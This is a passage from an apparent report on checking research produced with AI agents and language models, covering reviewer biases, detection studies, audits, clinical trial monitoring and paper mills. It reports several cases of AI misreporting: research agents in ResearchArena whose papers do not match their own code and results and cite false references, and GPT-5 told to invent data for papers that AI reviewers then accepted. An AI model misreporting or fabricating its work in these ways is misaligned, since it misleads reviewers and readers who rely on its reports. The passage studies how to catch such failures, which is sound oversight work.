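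Human reviewers would not be fully independent of the models or of one another. Knight and Leveson's students worked without AI and still made some of the same mistakes, and scientists who learned from the same textbooks may all accept the same bad method. Models learn from what people write, so they may also inherit human biases. Spiro compared average forecasting biases on five topics and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' biases and those of humans before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Both the humans and the models overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points. Five topics provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that a human reviewer may be least useful where a model has learned a popular misconception.

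Disagreement between models can also help a laboratory decide which results its few human reviewers should see. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and 63% of the others. Reviewers could start with the disputed results, but they should also check a random sample of the unanimous ones, because an error that every model makes produces no disagreement.

People's judgements may become less independent if they consult the models first. Spiro tested whether Metaculus forecasts shifted towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, and found no clear effect beyond a general movement towards the truth. But the forecasters were unusually skilled, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. An easy precaution would be for human reviewers to examine the data and write down their own judgement before they read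 the agent's.

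## Fluent write-ups and the signs reviewers take for careful work

Journal referees seldom see the records behind a paper, and Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that many of them are overburdened early-career researchers. They therefore look for signs of care in the paper itself. Clear prose suggests that the authors understand their subject, and a full reference list suggests that they have read the earlier work. Apt caveats suggest that they know where their results are weak, and tidy tables and correct notation suggest that they were just as careful in the laboratory. These signs don't prove that the work was careful, but they used to take time and knowledge to produce, so they were presumably more common in careful papers. A language model can now produce all of them in minutes.

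### What makes a sign informative

Economists call such signs signals. The standard model, which Michael Spence published in 1973, explains why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful. If able people need less effort than others to earn a degree, mainly able people will get one.

The same reasoning applies to a table of results. Suppose a complete table for 12 experimental conditions improves a paper's chance of acceptance, and authors consider that improvement worth 20 hours of work. An author with good records can make the table in 2 hours. A careless author would need 40 hours to search old files, repeat lost runs or invent numbers that agree with one another. Only the careful author makes the table, so a referee who sees one can infer care. The sign separates the two authors as long as

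cost to the careful author < benefit < cost to the careless author

Now suppose a language model cuts the time needed to make the table to 3 minutes for the careful author and 30 minutes for the careless one. The careless author still needs ten times as long, but the benefit now far outweighs the time for both, so both make the table and it no longer distinguishes them.

Signs of careful work are never perfectly reliable, but they still lose their value when careless papers show them as often as careful ones do. Imagine 100 papers, 60 of them careful. If 90% of the careful papers and 30% of the careless ones have tidy tables, a referee will see 54 careful and 12 careless papers with tidy tables, so a tidy table raises the chance that a paper is careful from 60% to 82%. If 98% of both kinds have tidy tables, the chance stays at 60%. A referee who still relies on the old rule will be 82% confident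 that a paper with tidy tables is careful, when only 60% of such papers are.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found this pattern in written applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace. Before language models, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, and tailored applications predicted successful work. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it stopped predicting success. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

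The two economists also simulated the earlier market without written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These estimates come from a model of one market, and a referee has more information than an employer reading a short pitch. But readers may also be slow to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still formed overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI writing tools were already widely used.

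### Complex prose in 2.1 million preprints

The largest study of this change in science is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It draws on 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. They date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

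To detect AI-assisted writing, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They used the differences to estimate the share of sentences in each later abstract that a model had written or altered. If the share was above 10%, they classed the paper as AI-assisted and counted its authors as adopters from then on.

Adopters then posted 36% more papers than comparable non-adopters on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase ranged from 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the repository and the authors' backgrounds. On arXiv, adopters posted about 0.8 extra papers a year, up from an average of 2.4 in 2022.

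The team measured the complexity of each abstract's writing with a reversed version of a standard readability score:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −29. With 2 syllables per word, it scores about −12. Longer words and sentences raise the score, so it measures how academic a text sounds more than how clear it is.

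Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since 2023. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This reversal appeared in all three repositories and remained after the team controlled for field and month of posting. It also appeared when they used referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Promotional language showed the same reversal, but the pattern was much weaker for sentence length alone, so the effect seems to come mainly from word choice.

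One plausible explanation is that complexity may partly reflect people's command of the subject when they write a paper themselves, and how much of the model's draft they leave unedited when they write with AI.

The study cannot show that the more complex AI-assisted papers were scientifically worse, because it measures quality only by referees' decisions. Referees who dislike chatbot-like prose may have rejected some sound papers for their style. Referees were less likely to accept papers with more complex AI-written language, so if such language often disguises weak work, as Kusumegi's team concludes, the disguise does not seem to have worked on average. The results are better evidence that academic-sounding prose is no longer a sign of good work than that it gets bad papers published.

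It is also unclear how much of the extra output the models caused, since people who were about to write more papers may have been keener to try them. The detector covered only abstracts, could not identify which co-author had used a model, and probably missed heavily edited text. Its estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of a commercial detector. The data end in mid-2024, before models that reason at length and before most research agents.

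### ResearchArena: the same papers with and without their files

Agents' papers allow a more direct test, because someone can review a paper alone and then again with its code and logs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* with ResearchArena, a simple program that takes a coding agent from a topic to a finished paper. Three agents each attempted 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers for about $9 each.

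Every paper had three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, scored only the manuscript, using ICLR's 0 to 10 scale. The three agents then reviewed all the papers. They had read-only access to the files and could look up references online. Finally, two members of the research team inspected each paper and its files. The last two columns of the table come from this human inspection.

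| Agent and model | Manuscript-only score | Artifact-aware score | Papers that did not match their artifacts | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The manuscript-only reviewer also scored 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. They averaged 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate, so Claude Code's papers looked about as good as a typical human submission. But nearly a third of Claude Code's papers did not match their own results or code. These mismatches include wrong settings and missing components as well as wrong numbers, so not all of them are fabrication.

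The signs of care were misleading. Claude Code wrote the longest papers, with the most figures and tables, and the manuscript-only reviewer scored it half a point higher than Codex, although its papers failed to match their artifacts about six times as often as Codex's. With the files available, the gap in scores shrank to less than 0.1. Formal notation was also a misleading sign of rigour, since Kimi Code, the least reliable agent, used the most equations per paper, while Codex used the fewest and stated no theorems.

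Caveats were a better sign of careful work, but an incomplete one. Codex often acknowledged that its work was a pilot or feasibility study. The inspectors still judged 41% of its papers underpowered, meaning the experiments were too limited to support much of a conclusion. Both kinds of AI review gave credit for honesty about negative results, though Zhang's team thinks human referees would not count that honesty as a strength.

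The manuscript-only reviewer was not very good at judging human papers either. Judging by its written comments, it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. On average, it scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, while human referees scored them 1.52 points higher. The human gap is bound to be larger because the referees' scores helped decide which papers were accepted. The reviewer's comments supported accepting only 41% of Claude Code's papers, a lower rate than for the rejected human papers, so the similar average score makes the agent look better than the full reviews do.

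Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower artifact-aware scores to what reviewers found in the files. This is probably partly right, but the reviewers and their instructions also changed, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from access to the files. No one gave the human papers an artifact-aware review either, which might have lowered their scores too. The mismatch rates are stronger evidence because people measured them by comparing papers with files, but they cover only three agents in one field, all running on models now several versions old.

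### AI reviewers that raised concerns and accepted anyway

Zhang's agents tried to do research, but in *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It invented data, then made figures and tables from them. The researchers told it to use one or all of five tactics: claiming extraordinary gains, choosing flattering comparisons, adding elaborate statistics, polishing the presentation, and hiding a gap in a proof.

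Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers without seeing any files. The researchers had first run these reviewers on 200 real ICLR submissions to choose two pass marks. The first, an average score of 7, brought the panel's acceptance rate as close as possible to the conference's 32%. The second was 6.67, because real papers scoring above that had at least an even chance of acceptance.

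Among the papers with no research behind them, the panel most often accepted those that claimed extraordinary gains, with 67% accepted at the stricter pass mark and 82% at the looser one. Those that used flattering comparisons were accepted least often, at 32% and 49%, but even they did as well as real submissions.

At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the tactic. But o3, which raised most of these concerns, still gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged. The figures for o4-mini were higher, reaching 100% for some tactics, but they mean little because it raised so few concerns.

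Jiang and colleagues then explicitly asked the reviewers to check for fabrication while reviewing 100 papers, half real and half invented. The share of papers with at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers that deserved them. The reviewers were still poor at telling real papers from invented ones. o3 was right 67% of the time and the other two no more than 50%. When asked only to detect fabrication, o3 flagged 98% of the invented papers but also 84% of the real ones.

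The team recommends requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a conference accepts any flagged paper, so that a warning doesn't get lost in an average. This would create a lot of extra work with a reviewer like o3, which flagged 45% of the real papers even when it combined the check with a normal review.

These reviewers are old by now, but newer ones don't clearly solve the problem. In October 2026, Hamroun gave four current models 200 articles that leading journals had published that year (*Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, 2026). The models recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of their reviews, with individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The best model caught 60.5% of the flaws and the worst caught 17%. A harsh verdict on a published article isn't necessarily wrong, but a model that gives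 every paper one doesn't help an editor choose between them.

The same month, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reported that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with Hamroun's result, because an AI review can be more useful than an expert's and still miss a planted flaw, which the expert may also miss. Even a better reading of the manuscript would not reveal which run produced each number.

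### Invented references and placeholder tables

Human referees also miss false signs of care, even ones that are easy to check. Confirming that a cited paper exists takes about a minute. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It found 100 invented citations in 53 of them, or about 1%, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

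*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these citations by their main fault. Sixty-six were complete inventions, 27 mixed true and false details, such as real co-authors with a title they never wrote, and four had a working link that led to a different paper. Ansari argues that referees missed the citations because each was plausible in more than one way. That may be true of some, but others were not plausible at all, such as one by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and another by "Firstname Lastname". A simpler explanation is that referees rarely read the reference list closely, and that its length and formatting were enough to reassure them.

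Other fields and conferences have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

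Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references in four large collections of papers were invented by language models. They searched for 111 million references by title and counted those that no database contained. Some references had already failed this test before ChatGPT's release because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team attributed only the increase since then to language models. They estimated that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few, scattered among real ones.

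Existing checks removed few invented references. About 79% got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. When researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there.

An audit in *The Lancet* found a similar trend in biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers citing a nonexistent paper rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the idea came after an AI tool put an invented reference into a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but the journal's editor caught it.

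The two audits found the same trend but different rates. The totals for the *Lancet* audit in The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* work out at about 39 references per paper. 林 reports a rate of 57 invented references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, which would be about 1.4 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 27 per 10,000 for biomedical journals in August 2025, nearly 20 times as many. The *Lancet* audit excluded references without an identifier from the PubMed database, which invented ones may often lack, and Practical Neurology notes that the audit did not estimate how many it missed. Zhao's figure may count some real but obscure sources as invented.

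A full list of references is now little evidence of care, but an invented reference is still a good reason to examine the rest of the paper. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted, and in ResearchArena the agents with more false references also had more papers that did not match their artifacts. Journals could find many of these references automatically. But authors and agents could run the same software before submitting, and then even a careless paper would list only references that exist.

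A paper can also contain a complete table of results before anyone has run the experiments. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists submissions to ICLR 2027 whose own text says that some results are hypothetical. In one of them, notes on five tables describe the values as "simulated placeholder results" that should be replaced with real ones. Shah adds that this doesn't establish whether the authors used AI or meant to mislead anyone. Without the notes, a referee might have had no way to tell that the results weren't real.

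### Who gains when good prose is cheap

Good English was never a fair sign of careful science. The effort it took depended on an author's native language as well as on how much care they took, so a careful chemist in Seoul might have had to work harder for a polished paper than a careless one in Boston. Language models reduce that handicap. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that output on bioRxiv rose by 89% among adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with about 40% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names and workplaces are crude evidence of someone's first language, and a rise in output doesn't show that the papers are better. But if referees used to mark down sound work for its English, some of the information lost now that fluent writing is easier was prejudice, and science is better off without it.

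Referees who can no longer judge papers by their style may look harder at the methods, which would be an improvement. They may also rely on the authors' reputations, as Kusumegi's team warns, which would take away much of what non-native writers had gained. AI reviewers may do the same, since King and Worthington cite evidence that they can favour famous authors and institutions.

Reputation is of some use as a sign of careful work. Zhao's team found that senior authors on papers with invented references had published less than those on comparable papers, by 27% in biomedical journals and by more than 60% in the preprint collections. But these are averages, and a referee who relied on them would be harder on every newcomer, including the careful ones. The invented references also tended to credit prominent scientists. When their listed authors matched real people, those people had 69% more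 publications than the people credited in comparable real references.

An author's prestige can also be faked. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) reports on a *Times Higher Education* investigation into obscure journals that published AI-generated papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, learned of one such paper under Said's name from a Google Scholar alert. After Said complained, the journal kept the paper online but replaced Said's name with someone else's, then changed the name again two days later.

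## Checking when output grows faster than reviewers

The volume formula given earlier is undetected errors = reports × errors per report × (1 − detection rate). A laboratory might produce 100 reports a year with five errors in each. If its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 100 go undetected. If agents raise the output to 1,000 reports and the other two rates stay the same, 1,000 errors go undetected. But if the same reviewers have to hurry and catch only half, 2,500 go undetected. That is 25 times the original number from ten times the output, with no change in the number of errors per report.

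The detection rate could fall much further if the laboratory hires nobody. If each hour of review finds the same fraction of the errors still left in a report, spreading the same hours over ten times as many reports would cut the detection rate from 80% to about 15%. The reviewers would catch more errors, 743 instead of 400, but miss 4,257. Under this simple assumption, they could never catch more than about 800 errors a year, however many reports arrived.

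More careful agents would offset some of this. If output rose tenfold and errors per report fell tenfold, the total number of errors would stay the same. Someone reading a single report would be better off, because that report is less likely to be wrong, but a regulator worried about any dangerous drug getting through would not, because the total number of errors matters more there.

### Submissions and reviewers

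The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest AI conferences. Verma reports nearly 29,000 submissions to its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Other totals differ, presumably because people counted at different stages. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports more than 30,000 abstracts and nearly 26,000 submitted papers, of which 22,977 reached full review.

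The conference did find enough people. Its committee nearly tripled to more than 28,000 members, growing faster than the number of papers, and every paper in review had at least two human reviews. But the quality of reviews may have suffered. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that this kind of growth forces conferences to recruit less experienced reviewers and give them less time. The detection rate can therefore fall even when there are more reviewers per paper.

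Journal editors describe a similar strain. Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) quotes Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, as saying that AI makes articles sound better but "the underlying argument isn't quite there". An editor presumably has to read more of such a paper before rejecting it. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, argued in August 2026 that science corrects itself only if people correct errors as fast as others create them. Hu thinks they no longer do, partly because of fraudulent papers.

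Mathematics has had the most sudden increase in output. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics.

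Mathematicians have an unusual advantage in handling this volume. Of these results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A reviewer still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but does not have to follow the proof. Toxicologists have no equivalent, because no program can confirm from a data file that a technician weighed the correct rat.

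*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how far output could outgrow human reading. Ten thousand agents that each write 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second would produce nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts all the agents' working text, and nobody who supervises human scientists reads their every thought. Still, reviewers would be overwhelmed even if they needed to see only 1% of the text.

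### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors become rare. The evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a finding by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

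Later experiments mostly confirm this low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell rare targets from other objects about as well as common ones, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a rare target. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not reliably differ from novices.

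A small calculation shows why people might behave this way. Suppose an inspector gets a noisy impression of how suspicious each item is, and targets score on average three standard deviations higher than harmless items. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the inspector misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of harmless items. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation increases misses to 31% and cuts false alarms to 0.6%. If 10 items in 1,000 are targets, the lower threshold leads to about 67 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms, and the higher one to about 9. The higher threshold is therefore sensible if all mistakes are equally bad. In a safety review, however, a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary question.

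Adding a second person may not solve the problem. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses, but only one increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, and it also caused more false alarms. A laboratory could try something similar by planting known errors in some reports, which would also let it measure its reviewers' detection rate. Shorter sessions might help too, since Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention.

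The size of the effect in research review is hard to predict. Caruso's team found signs of publication bias, and the effect was larger when people received feedback after every image, which reviewers seldom get. Searching an image also differs greatly from spending hours on a report. Errors are not yet rare for many agents, since most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check.

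The effect should matter more for the best agents, but it would not cancel out their advantage. With Wolfe's miss rates, if half of 1,000 reports were flawed, reviewers would miss 35 of the 500 flawed reports. If only 1% were flawed, they would miss 3 of 10. That is a large improvement, but reviewers would miss only 0.7 on average if they stayed as alert as in the first case.

A related problem is automation complacency. Lermen cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the finding that people supervising automation double-check less after the first few rounds of correct output. The evidence concerns older kinds of automation, but Lermen expects the problem to be worse in AI research because the work is hard to spot-check. An inspector who has found no errors in 50 reports from one agent has good reason to trust it more, but may still read the 51st report lightly after the developer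 has replaced the model.

### Auditing a random sample

Random audits cope much better with volume. An auditor draws n reports at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all the reports were flawed, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about

3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean audits, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the reports are flawed. More exactly, if 1% or more were flawed, an audit of this size would come out clean no more than about 5% of the time. One flawed report among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

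The formula doesn't include the total number of reports, so the same 300 audits support the same limit whether the agent has written 3,000 reports or 3 million. A laboratory can therefore measure an agent's error rate without hiring reviewers in proportion to the agent's output. But a 1% limit allows up to 30 flawed reports among 3,000 and up to 30,000 among 3 million. An auditor would need 300,000 clean audits to be confident that no more than 30 of the 3 million reports were flawed.

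The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only a share d of flawed reports, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). For an auditor who misses 30% of them, as Wolfe's volunteers missed rare targets, the limit after 300 clean audits is 1.4%. If the auditor never notices a certain kind of error, d is zero and the audit sets no limit on that kind. For example, 300 clean manuscript-only reviews would provide almost no information about misattributed numbers.

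The auditor must also draw the sample at random. Neither the agent nor the people running it should choose the reports or know the choice in advance. Three hundred numbers from three reports are not 300 independent draws, because a single mistake may affect a whole report. The limit applies only to the set of reports the auditor sampled from, not to reports from the next model.

Even a perfect audit measures only the average error rate, and decisions often rest on one result. Suppose 10 of 1,000 results are wrong. Wrong results can be unusually striking, so 5 of them might be among the 10 most striking results. Someone who acts on one of those 10 would then have a 50% chance of being misled, although the overall error rate is 1%. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug should therefore have someone check the key study directly, however well the laboratory does in random audits.

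### From full checking to risk-based monitoring in clinical trials

Clinical trials have already moved away from checking everything. In source data verification, a monitor compares entries in a trial's database with the patients' original records. Good Clinical Practice never required this for every entry, but companies traditionally relied on it, and it could account for a quarter of a trial's cost.

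Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, examined 1,168 trials to see what companies got for the money they spent on checking data. All methods of data cleaning together corrected 3.7% of the entries. In the median trial, source data verification corrected 1.1%. That figure probably overstates the contribution of verification, because the researchers credited it with corrections that merely followed soon after a check. On the other hand, they could not separate critical data from trivial data, and they worked for drug companies that could save money by checking less, or for Medidata, which supplies trial software.

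The I-SPY COVID trial, which enrolled 1,111 patients, provided a more direct test. It replaced source data verification with a short daily checklist and central monitoring. After the trial had stopped testing its drugs, a government funder asked for traditional checks anyway. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, report that monitors checked 340,532 data fields from 333 patients and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. The changes moved the recorded day of recovery for nine patients and added two missing adverse events, but did not alter the conclusion about any drug. The checks took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 per changed field.

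Abbasi and colleagues were assessing their own trial. The sites and monitors chose which patients to check, so the 0.36% did not come from a random audit, and the unchecked records could be worse. However, an earlier study had a similar result. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* compared fully verified data from a 533-patient trial with the unverified version. According to Sheetz and colleagues, most of the discrepancies were random copying errors and the main conclusions did not change. Full verification also missed four patients who should not have been in the trial.

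By then regulators were already encouraging companies to check more selectively. The FDA said in 2013 that monitoring focused on the most critical data and procedures was more likely to protect patients and data than routine visits and complete verification, as quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014). The international guideline on Good Clinical Practice adopted risk-based monitoring in December 2016, according to *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British trials. In a randomised study, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) then found that monitoring adapted to risk was not worse than extensive site visits by more than a margin set in advance. They add that monitors who concentrated on verifying records had often overlooked systematic problems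 in how a trial was run.

These studies mostly count the errors that monitors found, and monitors may have missed some. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a 2024 review, found no absolute measurement of how accurate source data verification is. It warns against cutting back without knowing what the remaining checks would miss. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the case for full checking, since nobody knows how much that misses either.

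The lesson applies only partly to AI agents. Trials can tolerate random copying errors because they affect all treatment groups about equally and partly cancel out in the averages. An agent's script might make the same mistake in every record, which would not cancel out. Sampling easily finds that kind of mistake, because it appears in any record a reviewer checks, but can miss one that affects only a few unusual records. If a script mishandles the 0.5% of patients who changed dose, a random sample of 300 records has a 22% chance of including none of them.

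Random sampling therefore works best alongside checks aimed at particular risks. A laboratory could trace every number behind its main safety conclusion, examine unusual cases closely and sample the rest. It could also run statistical checks that take little effort on all the data, as central monitors do in clinical trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, lists central statistical monitoring among the methods with stronger evidence.

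### AI as a source of extra checking

AI can also review papers, which could add to the supply of reviewers that this comparison has so far treated as nearly fixed. AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, in addition to the human reviews. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a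 human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical.

Only 14% of the committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. For some of the others, it may have confirmed what they already thought. When an AI reviewer reports an error, someone still has to judge whether the objection is right and important before the error is fixed. If each AI review lists ten weaknesses and two of them matter, the human reviewer gains useful information but also more work. The detection rate in the volume formula should therefore count only the errors that someone acts on.

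Authors can catch errors earlier by checking their own papers before sharing them. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports evidence that many now do. His team had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, extract the main theorems from mathematics papers on arXiv and search for counterexamples, or specific cases where a theorem fails. The team verified each counterexample and classified the error by severity.

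| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Gap in the wording, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The later figure for major errors represents just two of 137 papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the drop, because if the rate had stayed at 5.95%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer major errors only about 1% of the time. The share of papers with no counterexample also rose sharply, and that change is based on many more papers.

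Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. This fits what colleagues told Gehrunger, and more than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI. But Gehrunger also suggests a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that AI helped write, which would be another case of a shared blind spot. The two samples might also differ in their mix of subjects, or AI-assisted authors might state their theorems more carefully.

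Even if Gehrunger's main explanation is right, the true error rate probably fell by less than these figures suggest, because authors may have checked their drafts with models similar to the study's. If 10% of papers contained a major error and the study's model could find 60% of these errors, the reported rate would be 6%. If three-quarters of authors then ran the same model on their drafts and fixed everything it found, the reported rate would fall by 75%, to 1.5%. But the 4% of papers with errors the model cannot find would be unchanged, so the true rate would fall by only 45%, to 5.5%.

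That would still be a large gain for very little reviewing time. To measure the gain, mathematicians could draw papers at random from both periods and have specialists check them without using the same model. Checking two hundred papers from each period would be a lot of work, but the amount would not grow with the number of papers on arXiv.

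## Paper mills: what mass-produced research did to existing safeguards

A paper mill is a business that mass-produces low-quality or fabricated papers and sells authorship on them. Mills are the closest science has come to a full-scale test of its safeguards against mass-produced unsound research, and they were operating well before language models could write papers. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that journals published more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in 20 years.

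### How a mill produces and places a paper

The typical customer is a researcher or doctor who needs publications to get a job or a promotion. The mill often starts from a template of ready-made sentences in which only the technical terms change. One template might describe how a molecule affects a type of cancer by acting on a second molecule. Ten choices for each of these three terms would give 1,000 different papers. The mill adds invented results and pictures, sometimes reusing pictures from a stock, and may send the manuscript to several journals at once. It also sells places on the author list, so the people listed may never have met. Scancar's team cites an investigation of a Russian mill that sold papers to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries.

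A mill's customers want published papers, so the mill also has to get their papers past editors. One method is to suggest fake reviewers. *Challenges of retractions*, a National Academies slide set, links 1,517 papers in 380 journals to a mill that did this. Another method is to use a broker who can guarantee publication. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses archived web pages to track one such broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which offered 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Many articles in these journals were unrelated to the journal's subject, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

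Some editors seem to cooperate with paper mills. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, names the editor who accepted each article, so Richardson's team could look for editors whose articles were later retracted, or formally withdrawn, unusually often. The journal has retracted about one article in 400, so an editor who accepted 400 articles would expect about one retraction, and ten would be very hard to explain by bad luck. The team tested all 18,329 editors, adjusting for the year of publication and the number of tests. It ran a similar test on comments at PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers.

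The team flagged 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total. These editors handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Their retraction rate was about 6%, compared with 0.2% for all other editors.

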